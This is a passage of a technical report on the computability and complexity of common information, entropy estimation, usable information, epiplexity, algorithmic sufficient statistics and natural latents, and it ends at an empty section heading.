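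Finding the common part only requires deciding reachability, that is, whether a path joins two given vertices. A search can guess a path one step at a time and store only its current position and the number of steps taken. This puts reachability in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and no time limit. *Lecture 14*, from a University of Massachusetts course, lists reachability on exponentially large graphs as a complete problem for this class, which contains all of NP.

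Those results are published, but the step from them to K is derived here. Take any program that uses polynomial memory, and give it a clock so that it always stops with "yes" or "no". Let the vertices of a graph be the possible contents of its memory, with all the "yes" endings merged into one vertex and all the "no" endings into another. Link each vertex to the one that follows it in the computation. Every vertex leads to exactly one of the two endings, so the graph consists of two trees. Add a link between the program's starting point and "yes". The graph still has two components if the program answers "yes", because the link lies inside one tree, but only one if it answers "no", because the link joins the two trees.

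A small sampling circuit can turn this graph into a distribution. It picks a random vertex as X and sets Y to either the same vertex or one that X links to. To balance the components, the circuit skips this step 99.8% of the time and outputs (yes, yes) or (no, no) with equal probability. K is then more than 0.99 bits if the program answers "yes" and exactly 0 if it answers "no". Telling these cases apart is therefore as hard as any problem in PSPACE. With t independent copies, the gap grows to more than 0.99t bits while the circuit grows only t-fold, so even very crude estimates of K are hard to compute.

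However, this argument relies on the fragility of K, because the link that decides the answer has a very small probability. That link would not matter under a definition that allowed a little disagreement.

### Entropy and equal rows

Entropy is much less fragile, but it too is hard to compute from a circuit. Suppose two circuits generate distributions whose entropies differ by more than one bit. Goldreich and Vadhan (1998), in *Comparing Entropies in Statistical Zero-Knowledge with Applications to the Structure of SZK*, proved that deciding which entropy is larger is complete for statistical zero-knowledge, or SZK. In an SZK problem, a powerful prover can convince a verifier that the answer is yes while revealing almost nothing else. SZK includes a problem equivalent to computing discrete logarithms, so an efficient algorithm for comparing entropies would break much of cryptography, which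 relies on discrete logarithms being hard to compute.

Goldreich and Vadhan's *On the complexity of computational problems regarding distributions (a survey)* explains that estimating the entropy of a single circuit is equally hard. Allowing a larger error hardly helps. The entropy of t independent copies of a circuit is t times the entropy of one, so dividing an estimate for all the copies by t also divides its error by t. Estimating entropy to within n^0.99 bits for circuits of size n is therefore as hard as estimating it to within one bit.

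If Y = X, then K, I(X;Y), J and G all equal H(X), so estimating any of them is at least as hard as estimating entropy. If discrete logarithms are hard, no efficient algorithm can estimate any of the four to within one bit from a sampling circuit.

Computing the minimal sufficient statistic is hard for a related reason. Before merging two values of X, we have to know whether they lead to the same distribution of Y. Goldreich and Vadhan's survey covers the problem of comparing two distributions given as circuits, which is SZK-complete even when the distributions are guaranteed to be either almost identical or almost completely disjoint. Deciding whether to merge is therefore hard even without borderline cases.

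### Inference and a summary that makes estimation harder

A Bayesian network is another kind of succinct description. It generates variables one at a time, each from a few earlier ones, so sampling from it is easy. The hard task is inference, which means finding the probability of one variable given the observed values of others.

Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. To see why, suppose a fair coin toss sets each true-or-false variable in a logical formula, and let E be 1 if the resulting values make the formula true. Then P(E = 1) is positive exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

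Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too. A small change to the example shows how. Toss another coin Z and 20 spare coins. If Z = 1, let E record the truth of the formula as before. If Z = 0, let E be 1 only when all the other coins land heads. Suppose we observe E = 1. If no assignment satisfies the formula, Z must be 0. Otherwise, at least 2²⁰ outcomes have Z = 1 and only one has Z = 0, so Z is almost certainly 1. We could therefore tell whether the formula can be true from an estimate of P(Z = 1 | E = 1) with an error as large as 0.49.

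Without the condition E = 1, about ten thousand samples are enough to estimate any probability to within a percentage point or so. The condition makes the problem hard because E = 1 may be so rare that it never appears in the samples. Some constructions of natural latents use resampling, which has the same problem because it requires conditional sampling.

Inference can be hard even if every outcome has positive probability. Montanari (2014), in *Computational Implications of Reducing Data to Sufficient Statistics*, uses a theorem by Sly and Sun about a model in which neighbouring vertices of a graph tend to take opposite values. Each vertex i has a value xᵢ of 0 or 1 and exactly k ≥ 3 neighbours. The weight of a configuration x is

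h(x) = exp(2β · number of edges whose ends differ).

To turn weights into probabilities, we have to divide by their sum, Z₀. Assuming RP ≠ NP, a slightly stronger version of P ≠ NP that also covers randomised algorithms, no efficient algorithm can approximate Z₀ when β > artanh(1/(k−1)), which is about 0.55 for k = 3. This holds even if we allow an error factor that grows exponentially with the number of vertices, at some small fixed rate. Below that threshold, efficient algorithms can approximate Z₀ to any accuracy.

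Montanari then gives each vertex an unknown parameter θᵢ that makes the value 1 more or less likely:

P(x) ∝ h(x) · exp(Σ θᵢxᵢ).

The task is to estimate θ from samples of x. The averages of the xᵢ over the samples are a sufficient statistic, so they keep all the information the samples contain about θ. But unless RP = NP, no efficient algorithm can estimate θ from the averages alone.

The reason is that such an algorithm would also compute Z₀. Let F(τ) be the maximum, over all distributions with averages τ, of the entropy plus the expected value of log h(x). F is concave, its maximum is log Z₀, and its slope at τ is minus the θ that produces those averages. An algorithm that converts averages into θ therefore gives the slope of F everywhere. We could follow the slope up to the maximum, then find log Z₀ by approximating F at a point where that is easy and integrating the slope along a path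 from there to the maximum.

The raw samples make the task easy. An algorithm can estimate θᵢ by keeping only the samples in which all k neighbours of vertex i are 0. Among these, the ratio of ones to zeros at vertex i approaches exp(2βk + θᵢ), which gives θᵢ. The averages do not record which values occurred together, so this method cannot use them. An observer with unlimited time could learn just as much about θ from the averages alone, but for an efficient algorithm, losing the raw samples can turn an easy problem into an intractable one.

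### A shared seed that nobody can extract

In cryptography, X and Y can share a lot of information that no efficient algorithm can use. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from truly random bits. Such generators exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it, and their existence would imply P ≠ NP.

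Suppose we stretch a random 256-bit seed into 2,000 bits, and let X be the first half of the result and Y the second. Each half is much longer than the seed, so we would expect each to determine the seed. If both do, the seed is the common part, and K, I(X;Y), J and G are all 256 bits.

However, no efficient algorithm can distinguish X and Y from independent random strings. Suppose Alice and Bob have efficient functions f and g with f(X) = g(Y) 99% of the time. Checking whether f(X) = g(Y) is an efficient test, so f and g must also agree about 99% of the time on independent random strings. This requires f to take a single value about 99% of the time. Alice and Bob can therefore efficiently agree on little more than a constant, even though each holds a string that determines all 256 shared bits.

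### What samples can certify

If we have only samples, there is a limit to what we can learn about the distribution, however much we compute. Suppose we draw 1,000 strings of 1,000 bits each and see no string twice. The source may be uniform over all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, with an entropy of 1,000 bits. But it could also be uniform over some unknown set of 10⁸ strings, with an entropy of about 27 bits, and we would still see no repeats 99.5% of the time. A method that guarantees a lower bound on entropy for every possible source must therefore allow for the smaller value.

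McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, turn this into a general theorem. Suppose a method takes N samples of (X,Y), with N at least 50, and returns a number that is a valid lower bound on I(X;Y) with probability at least 0.99, whatever the distribution. Then for every distribution, with probability at least 0.96, the number it returns is at most

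2 ln N + 5,

measured in nats. For a million samples, this is about 47 bits. Certifying 100 bits would take at least 9 × 10¹³ samples.

The proof keeps the probabilities of the most common values in a distribution and spreads the remaining mass evenly over a number of values proportional to N². A rare value will hardly ever appear twice in a sample from either distribution, so the samples look alike, but the new distribution has an entropy of only about 2 ln N nats. Since I(X;Y), J and G never exceed H(X), a lower bound on any of them is also a lower bound on entropy and has the same limit.

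Samples can't certify a lower bound on K above zero. Mixing any distribution with a tiny amount of one that makes every pair possible gives a distribution with K = 0. If the amount is small enough, N samples will almost never reveal the change. A method whose lower bounds are right for every distribution must therefore almost always return zero or less.

These limits apply only to guarantees that hold for every distribution. A method that assumes something about the source can guarantee more, and an estimate without a guarantee may still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos propose estimating H(X) and H(X|Y) separately with trained predictors and subtracting. The result is neither an upper nor a lower bound, but in their synthetic experiments it was closer to the true value than methods based on lower bounds. The paper introducing MINE, a popular neural estimator, states that a polynomial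 number of samples guarantees accuracy, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in its proof.

### Measuring what a limited observer can use

Shannon's definitions count the 256 shared bits in the seed example because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restrict the observer to a chosen family V of predictors. A predictor f takes x and returns a probability distribution f[x] over the values of Y. It may also receive no input, written ∅. The uncertainty that remains is the average log loss of the best predictor in the family:

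H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[X](Y)].

Predictive V-information is the amount by which seeing X reduces this loss:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed size, it is the variance that a linear regression explains. In the seed example, it is close to zero when V contains only efficient predictors.

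Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase when data is processed. For example, a decrypted message is more useful to a computationally limited reader than the encrypted original. V-information also depends on the direction of prediction. If Y = h(X) for a one-way function h, Y is much easier to predict from X than X is from Y.

In return, V-information is easier to estimate. If log f[x](y) always lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the estimate from N samples has an error of at most

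4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ)/N),

where R measures how flexible the family is and typically shrinks like 1/√N. This doesn't contradict McAllester and Stratos, because the bound B also prevents V-information from exceeding 2B.

Xu and colleagues tested V-information on several tasks. In one, they tried to recover tree-shaped dependencies among 7 to 20 ten-dimensional variables. V-information gave much more accurate trees than three neural estimators of mutual information, even though its predictors had the wrong form for the data. In another, they tried to order shuffled video frames of moving digits. When the digits move deterministically, every pair of frames has the same mutual information, however far apart they are. V-information with an image-prediction network still recovered the order for frames less than nine steps apart.

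In a third experiment, Xu and colleagues trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from one family V of neural networks. Networks from other families could often still extract the attribute, which shows how much the choice of V matters.

### Separating structure from randomness

V-information measures how well an observer can predict, but not how much the observer has to learn to do so. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure both. Among all probability models P that run within a time limit T, they take the one that minimises

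|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity S_T(X), which measures learnable structure, and the second is the time-bounded entropy H_T(X), which measures what still looks random.

The output of a pseudorandom generator that stretches k bits to n has a Shannon entropy of at most k bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for polynomial time limits, its time-bounded entropy is nearly n and its epiplexity is nearly constant, so an efficient observer sees almost entirely noise. Distributions with provably high epiplexity are harder to find. Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove only that some distributions on n bits have an epiplexity of at least order log n.

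The quantity is still hard to compute when the observer is limited, because finding the best program is intractable. Finzi and colleagues therefore consider only neural networks and estimate how many bits it takes to describe a trained one. Their simpler method measures the area between the training loss curve and its final level. Their more rigorous method encodes the training process by having one network learn from another. The simpler estimate is typically several times larger, but the two rank datasets similarly.

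In one experiment, networks learned to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a simple rule. Rule 15 produced a regular pattern, with low time-bounded entropy and low epiplexity. Rule 30 produced a random-looking pattern, with high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Rule 54 produced both randomness and structure. The programs for all three rules are about equally short and run for the same number of steps.

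More computing power can also reduce epiplexity. In a second experiment with rule 54, networks with limited compute learned increasingly complicated shortcuts. Above a certain amount of compute, a network that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly. This network had probably learned the short rule itself.

The order of the data also affects epiplexity, although it doesn't affect Shannon entropy. Networks trained on chess games with the final position before the moves had higher epiplexity than networks trained on the same games with the moves first. After further training, they were also better at evaluating positions, but no better at solving chess puzzles. Text had more epiplexity than chess, and chess had more than images, where over 99% of the information counted as random. These results fit the idea that epiplexity reflects reusable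 structure, but Finzi and colleagues stress that this structure need not be relevant to any particular task.

### Is there a bounded common information?

Neither measure captures what two variables have in common, because epiplexity describes a single source of data and V-information depends on which variable is used to predict the other. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies usable information to similarity between learned representations, where direction also matters. Finzi and colleagues mention versions of sufficient statistics and the information bottleneck that account for computation, but only as possible future work.

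One candidate for a bounded K is the largest entropy of a label f(X) = g(Y), where f and g must run within a time limit T and may occasionally disagree. For the seed example it would be almost zero, as it should be. But with a fixed time limit there may be no single best label. The ordinary common part is unique because Alice and Bob can always combine two shared labels into a finer one. Computing both labels takes longer than computing either, so the combination may exceed the limit. They may then have to choose between labels that keep different information, a problem that also arises with mediators.

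We could define a bounded G as the length of the shortest message from which Alice and Bob can efficiently produce pairs that no efficient test distinguishes from the real ones. In the seed example, they need no message, because each can toss coins. Suppose instead that X and Y are the same string of 1,000 fair bits. A 256-bit message is enough, because both can stretch it with the same generator. But the bounded K is still 1,000 bits, because each of them can read out the whole string. For ordinary common information, K never exceeds G, but here the bounded K exceeds the bounded G. To restore the order, we would also have to replace the entropy in K with a measure of how random a label looks to an efficient observer.

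## Can the best summary of a single string be computed at all?

The quantities so far describe distributions, but often there is only one object to summarise, such as a genome or a photograph, and no list of alternatives with their probabilities. Algorithmic information theory measures the information in a single string of bits by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Unlike epiplexity, it sets no limit on how long programs can run, which makes the theory cleaner but most of its quantities uncomputable.

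The Kolmogorov complexity C(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. (Many authors write K(x), but this report uses K for Gács–Körner common information.) A million zeros have a very short program, while the results of a million coin tosses almost always need a program of about a million bits. The choice of programming language changes C(x) by at most a constant, because a fixed-length interpreter can translate one language into another (Doubrovinski, 2026, *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*). The conditional complexity C(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y.

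No algorithm computes C(x) for every x. Suppose one did. A program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity of at least a million. Such a string exists, because there are fewer programs shorter than a million bits than there are strings of a million bits. But the searching program itself might be only a few thousand bits long, and it prints a string that supposedly has no program under a million bits. (If the algorithm is longer than that, a larger number gives the same contradiction.)

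We can still approximate C(x) from above. We run all programs in parallel and record the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This length eventually reaches C(x), but we never know when, because a shorter program that is still running may yet print x. To rule that out, we would have to solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

### A model and an index

A program can describe x in two parts: a finite set S that contains x, and the position of x in a list of S. The first part takes C(S) bits and the second takes log₂|S|, so

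C(x) ≤ C(S) + log₂|S|,

up to a term of order log n for strings of n bits. The rest of this section ignores such terms. S is an algorithmic sufficient statistic for x if the two sides are nearly equal, and a minimal one if no simpler set achieves this. The set acts as a model that holds the regularities of x, and the index holds the noise.

Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, give the example of a random string followed by equally many zeros. With 1,000 bits in each half, C(x) is about 1,000, and some possible models are:

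| Set S | C(S) | log₂\|S\| | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 2,000 bits | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Those whose second half is all zeros | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Those that also share the first 400 bits of x | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Only x | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The sets in the last three rows are all sufficient, and the one in the second row is minimal. Those in the third and fourth rows overfit because they move random bits from the index into the model.

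In *Algorithmic Statistics*, Gács, Tromp and Vitányi (2001) connect this definition to the classical one by proving that a function of the data is a probabilistic sufficient statistic exactly when it is, with high probability, an algorithmic sufficient statistic. For example, if 1,000 tosses of a biased coin give 333 heads, the model is the set of all sequences of that length with 333 heads. Describing the set takes about 10 bits for the number of heads, and the index that identifies the observed sequence within it takes about 913 bits.

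The minimal model can leave out even a block that x repeats many times. Suppose x is a random block of 1,000 bits repeated twenty times. The set of all strings that repeat some 1,000-bit block twenty times has a very short description, and identifying x within that set takes 1,000 bits. The set is therefore sufficient, and the block itself counts as noise.

### The structure function

Kolmogorov proposed in the 1970s to look at models of every complexity at once. His structure function gives the size of the smallest model that α bits can describe:

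Φₓ(α) = min log₂|S|, over sets S that contain x and have C(S) ≤ α.

In the example with zeros, Φₓ(α) is 1,000 − α almost from the start, since each further bit in the model saves one bit in the index. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* (Vereshchagin and Vitányi, 2004) proves that Φₓ can have almost any shape for which Φₓ(α) + α never rises. For instance, some strings also have 2,000 bits and a complexity of 1,000, but their Φₓ(α) is 2,000 − α until α reaches about 1,000, and then it drops to zero. No model much simpler than such a string captures any of its regularity. Strings without a simple, well-fitting model are called non-stochastic.

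A model should also fit. The randomness deficiency of x in S is log₂|S| − C(x|S), the number of bits by which x is easier to describe than a typical member of S. Let βₓ(α) be the smallest deficiency that a model of at most α bits can achieve. Gács and colleagues had shown that βₓ(α) is at most Φₓ(α) + α − C(x), and Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that the two are equal:

βₓ(α) = Φₓ(α) + α − C(x).

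So at each level of complexity, the smallest model also fits as well as possible. The converse fails, as Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023) show in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* with the example S = {x,y}, where x and y are independent random strings of n bits. The deficiency of x in S is almost zero, but describing S takes 2n bits, twice as many as describing x.

### What a search can and cannot find

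We can approximate the structure function from above in the same way as C(x). We run all programs of at most α bits and keep the smallest set containing x that any of them has printed so far. We can replace this set with a smaller one only finitely many times, but we never know which replacement is the last.

The deficiency βₓ(α) is harder to approximate. A longer search may lower the estimate by finding a set that fits better, or raise it by finding a shorter description of x within an old set. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that no algorithm approximates βₓ steadily from above or from below, even roughly. They therefore recommend minimising the total length of the two-part description instead of the estimated deficiency. If the best description so far has 1,200 bits, then C(x) and the deficiency of x in the set it uses add up to at most about 1,200. An estimate of the deficiency alone comes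 with no upper bound.

Knowing C(x) would not be enough to find the minimal model. It would let us find a shortest program for x, by running all programs of that length until one prints x. We could also recognise a sufficient model when we found one. But a simpler sufficient model might still appear later, and Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that no algorithm can find a minimal sufficient statistic from x and C(x), even approximately. The complexity of that statistic can't be computed from them either. *Algorithmic statistics revisited* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2015) considers the range of α over which βₓ falls from a tenth of the length of x to nearly zero. No algorithm given x and C(x) can always find a point in this range, even if it is allowed to miss by a tenth of the length of x on either side.

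### Does the minimal model say anything about the string?

Another, more philosophical objection would apply even if we could compute minimal models. We can list all strings of complexity at most m in the order in which a parallel search finds them. If there are 13, we write 13 as 8 + 4 + 1 and cut the list into consecutive blocks of eight, four and one. If x is tenth on the list, its model is the block of four. Vereshchagin and Shen explain that for every model of x, there is an m for which the block containing x is at least as good.

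However, a block of 2ˢ strings contains the same information as a single number, the count of strings with complexity at most m − s. This number has nothing to do with x and amounts to knowing how many programs of a given length ever stop. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that the problem also arises beyond these artificial blocks. Whenever the total description length drops sharply at some α, every optimal model at that α contains the same information as the count for α. So if two unrelated strings have such drops at 500 bits, their best models there contain the same information. *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models* (2009) adds that a minimal sufficient statistic can also contain some noise unrelated to halting, but that under a slightly weaker definition it contains only halting information.

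One response is to allow only strong models. Vereshchagin and Shen call a model S of x strong if a short program computes S from x and stops on every other input. This is nearly the same as requiring S to be a block in some simple partition of all strings, much as a classical statistic partitions the values of X. For example, the set of all strings that begin with the same bits as x is strong, but the blocks from the list often are not. If a minimal sufficient model is strong, a short program that always stops can compute it from any other sufficient model, just as the classical minimal sufficient statistic is a function of every other sufficient statistic.

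The drawback is that some strings have no good strong models. For example, some 3,000-bit strings with complexity 2,000 have a sufficient model S with C(S) and log₂|S| both about 1,000. In every strong model of such a string, at least one of these two values is about 1,000 bits larger, even if the program that computes the model from x can be up to 1,000 bits long.

Another reply is that these strings hardly ever occur. Vereshchagin and Shen report a theorem that if a random process has a program of 500 bits, the chance that its output needs a model of more than about 600 bits is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. This weakens the objection, but it also makes the minimal model less useful. The patterns that rule 54 produced from random starting cells in the previous section have almost empty minimal models, because a short program generates all of them, so the structure that epiplexity measured in them exists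 only for an observer with limited time.

### Putting the time limit back

Let Cᵗ(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. We can compute this by running every candidate program for t steps, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length. If t is polynomial in the length of x, we can check a proposed program in polynomial time, so deciding whether Cᵗ(x) ≤ k is in NP and would take polynomial time if P = NP. Semenov and colleagues suggest that this dependence on P versus NP may be one reason why Kolmogorov published little on time limits. Another possible reason is that the number of steps depends on the type of machine.

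A time limit can greatly increase a string's complexity. For any computable limit t(n), some n-bit strings have no program shorter than n bits that prints them within t(n) steps, although a program of about log n bits prints them eventually. This program runs every program shorter than n bits for t(n) steps and prints the first n-bit string that none of them produced.

Time limits also explain the odd behaviour of minimal models. Let BB(α) be the longest running time of any halting program of at most α bits. BB grows faster than every computable function. Semenov and colleagues describe a theorem that βₓ(α) equals the number of extra bits needed to print x within BB(α) steps. A string therefore has a complex minimal model only if its shortest descriptions take an astronomically long time to run, so nobody could find that kind of regularity in practice.

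### What two strings share

The mutual information of two strings is

I(x:y) = C(x) + C(y) − C(x,y).

In the string version of Gács–Körner common information, the goal is to find a string z, with C(z) as large as possible, that short programs can compute from x alone and also from y alone. These programs can be on the order of log n bits long, so this version allows a little outside help, unlike the exact common part. Conditional complexity is a natural way to measure that help. Doubrovinski proves that, up to logarithmic terms, it is the only computability-based measure of how far one string determines another that satisfies a counting condition and accounts for re-encoding.

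Sometimes all the mutual information can be extracted. If x and y are overlapping pieces of one random string, then z is the overlap. In general it can't, and Shen (2011), in *Kolmogorov complexity as a language*, gives a geometric example. Take a plane whose coordinates come from a finite field with 2ⁿ elements, and let x be a random line in it and y a random point on that line. Each takes 2n bits to describe and the pair takes 3n, so I(x:y) = n. But every string z satisfies

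C(z) ≤ 2C(z|x) + 2C(z|y),

so a string that is easy to compute from both has almost no complexity.

The reason is similar to the earlier rectangle argument for the projective plane. A shared string of n bits would divide the lines and points into about 2ⁿ groups, each with 2ⁿ lines and 2ⁿ points. There are about 2³ⁿ pairs of a line and a point on it, so a typical group would have to contain 2²ⁿ of them. But two points lie on only one common line, so a group of this size can contain at most about 2^(1.5n) pairs.

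Two 2n-bit strings that share n bits have the same C(x), C(y) and C(x,y) as the line and point, so these three complexities don't determine how much common information can be extracted. Razenshteyn (2011), in *Common information revisited*, studies a graded version of the problem that resembles Wyner's network with one shared and two private links. The question is how short strings a, b and c can be if a and c together give x, and b and c together give y.

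### A secret key as long as the mutual information

Alice and Bob can do better if they can talk. Suppose Alice has the line, with slope a and intercept b, and Bob has the point (c,d). Alice announces a in public, and Bob computes b = d − ac, so both now know b. An eavesdropper who heard only a can't guess b, so it is a secret key of n bits, whose length equals their mutual information.

Romashchenko and Zimand (2017) prove in *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory* that this works for all pairs of strings. If Alice and Bob both know C(x), C(y) and C(x,y), a randomised protocol gives them a secret key of I(x:y) bits with high probability, and no protocol gives a longer one. They need to exchange about min{C(x|y), C(y|x)} bits. If a protocol with public random bits always uses less communication than that by a fixed fraction, its key has almost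 no bits on some inputs. For more than two people, the length of the longest key is the joint complexity of their strings minus the communication needed for everyone to learn all the strings. Three people who each hold one of three points on a line can agree on a key of n/2 bits.

In general, neither the three complexities nor an efficient protocol is available, although Romashchenko and Zimand can make the protocol run in polynomial time for strings that differ in a limited number of positions. The key is also not a summary in the sense of the earlier sections, because mutual information determines only its length. If Bob had announced c instead, the key would have been d, which is unrelated to b.

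### Natural latents for programs

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, and when one exists, its content is fixed up to a small error. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who developed the idea for random variables, carried it over to programs in 2024, using a version of Bayesian networks for strings. For two strings x₁ and x₂, a string M is a mediator if I(x₁:x₂|M), the mutual information that remains when M is given, is close to zero. A string N is a redund if C(N|x₁) and C(N|x₂) are both close to zero. The central fact is that every mediator nearly determines every redund:

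C(N|M) ≤ C(N|x₁) + C(N|x₂) + I(x₁:x₂|M).

The corresponding inequality holds for entropies, and Shen cites a theorem by Romashchenko that linear inequalities of this kind hold for complexities whenever they hold for entropies. If the three terms on the right are 10, 10 and 5 bits, then 25 bits of help, plus a logarithmic term, are enough to compute N from M. So if two people each find a natural latent for the same strings, a short program can compute either latent from the other, though it may take a very long time to run.

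Wentworth and Lorell did not prove that such latents exist for interesting strings, but there is a simple example. Let x₁ and x₂ both start with the same random block u and continue with independent random bits. Then u is a natural latent, even though a minimal model of either string would treat u as noise. The line and the point have no natural latent, because any redund is almost empty and so cannot account for their n bits of mutual information.

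A program Λ that turns independent random inputs into x₁ and x₂ would be a richer source of examples. Given Λ, the outputs share no information, so Λ is a mediator. It is a redund only if each output reveals the program. For example, if Λ contains a secret string and adds it bit by bit to the random input, each output looks completely random and reveals nothing about the secret.

We can check only half of what a proposed latent must satisfy. A short program that computes N from x₁ proves that C(N|x₁) is small. But I(x₁:x₂|M) is C(x₁|M) + C(x₂|M) − C(x₁,x₂|M), and a search for short programs bounds each term only from above. Because the last term is subtracted, these bounds don't bound the total.

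Adding time limits would avoid this problem in principle, but the inequality may no longer hold. Its proof uses the rule that C(x,y) = C(x) + C(y|x). According to Semenov and colleagues, Longpré and Mocas showed in 1993 that this rule fails for time-limited complexity if one-way functions exist. We would therefore need a different argument to show that efficient observers' latents agree.

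## What must be computed to find a natural latent, and which approximations keep its guarantee?

Natural latents are easier to work with for random variables than for strings, because we can compute every term in the definition from a table of their joint distribution. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask in *Natural Latents* when two agents who make the same predictions must also have matching concepts. Equal predictions alone don't ensure this, since models with very different internal variables can fit the same observations.

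The mediation error of a variable Λ is I(X;Y|Λ), and its two redundancy errors are H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y). An exact natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so all three errors are zero. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Either of two distant regions is enough to measure it, and given the temperature, the molecules in the two regions are nearly independent.

### Every mediator determines every redund

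Suppose W is a mediator and R = f(X) = g(Y) is a redund. Given W = w, X and Y are independent, so f(X) and g(Y) are too. Both equal R, so R is independent of itself given W = w and must be constant. Each value of W therefore determines the value of R.

The approximate version is the entropy counterpart of the inequality for strings in the previous section:

H(R|W) ≤ H(R|X) + H(R|Y) + I(X;Y|W).

To prove it, split H(R|W) into I(R;X|W) + H(R|X,W). The second term is at most H(R|X). For the first,

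I(R;X|W) ≤ I(R,Y;X|W) = I(X;Y|W) + I(R;X|Y,W),

and the last term is at most H(R|Y). If the mediation error is at most ε_med and each redundancy error is at most ε_red, then W determines R to within ε_med + 2ε_red bits.

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The majority in the first batch is a function of that batch, and given the second batch it has 0.058 bits of entropy left, nearly all from coins that are close to fair. So given the bias, the majority can have at most 0.058 bits of entropy left, and it actually has about 0.041 bits.

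### A guarantee of translation

Alice and Bob have the same predictive distribution for X and Y, and each explains the dependence with their own mediator. Alice wants to be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses. The theorem guarantees this if her variable is a natural latent, because it is then a redund and Bob's is a mediator.

Nothing weaker than a natural latent would give this guarantee. X and Y are each mediators, so Bob might be using either one. Alice's variable must then be a function of X alone and also of Y alone, which makes it a redund. If both agents use natural latents, each variable determines the other. Alice and Bob might be a person and an AI system, or a scientist and a later theorist whose theory explains the same data.

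The theorem shows that a translation exists, but the agents still have to find it. They also have to agree on how to divide the world into X and Y. Any dependence between X and Y that remains after conditioning on Bob's variable counts as mediation error and weakens the guarantee.

### When the predictions differ slightly

Two agents rarely have exactly the same predictive distribution. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that when their distributions agree only approximately, their natural latents can be completely different.

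Let X and Y be strings of a million bits. Alice believes that they are independent and uniformly random, so a constant is an exact natural latent for her. Bob assigns probability 0.999 to Alice's distribution and 0.001 to Y being a copy of a uniformly random X. The divergence of Bob's distribution from Alice's is only 0.0014 bits. But under Bob's distribution, I(X;Y) is about 1,000 bits, which is also the constant's mediation error. Bob needs a variable that equals the copied string if there is one and is blank otherwise. Its redundancy errors are 0.011 bits each, and its mediation error is practically zero. Its entropy is about 1,000 bits, so Alice's constant does not determine it.

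This can happen because a mixture weight that hardly affects the predictions is multiplied by a million shared bits. Seeing a little data can have the same effect. If Bob had initially given copying a weight of only 2⁻⁵⁰, the constant would have an error of about 10⁻⁹ bits. After seeing that the first 60 bits match, Bob would favor copying by about a thousand to one, and the natural latent for the remaining bits would be the rest of the string.

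One could reply that a short but decisive experiment should change which concepts are useful. Alice and Bob also disagree about something important, and agents that learn from similar data may not disagree in this way.

A later theorem partly solves this problem by showing that if a latent stays approximately natural when the weights of a mixture change, it is approximately natural for each distribution in the mixture. Bob's variable meets this condition because its redundancy errors are at most 1 bit each at any weight, but the constant does not. Agents who want to be understood by others with slightly different beliefs should therefore look for latents that stay natural when the weights change, which is a stronger requirement than being natural for one distribution.

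### The exact case takes linear time

Let V be the common part of X and Y. Every redund is a function of V, and every mediator determines V. An exact natural latent is both a redund and a mediator, so it equals V up to relabelling. One exists exactly when V is a mediator.

Since V is a function of X and of Y,

I(X;Y) = H(V) + I(X;Y|V) = K + I(X;Y|V).

So V is a mediator exactly when K = I(X;Y), and then J and G have the same value too, as the introduction noted.

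To test a table, we find its connected components with the graph search for the common part. Then, for every row x and column y in a component of mass m, we check whether

P(x,y) · m = P(x) · P(y).

Both steps take time linear in the size of the table. The small table from the introduction has one component, so m = 1, and it fails at the cell (x₁, y₄), where the entry is 0 but P(x₁) · P(y₄) = 1/12. The table with three fair bits, X = (A,B) and Y = (A,C), passes, and A is its natural latent.

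The NP-hardness of computing J therefore does not carry over to finding exact natural latents. If a table passes the test, J equals K and we can compute it immediately. If it fails, no exact natural latent exists, and we know this without computing J.

But few realistic tables pass. A table without zeros has a single component, so it passes only if X and Y are independent, and then the natural latent is a constant. Wentworth and Lorell expect the interesting cases to be approximate. For instance, suppose a Markov chain moves freely within each of several groups of states but rarely leaves a group. The group is then an approximate natural latent between the chain's state now and its state much later. But if every transition between groups is possible, however unlikely, the common part is a constant.

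### The price of an exact mediator and of an exact redund

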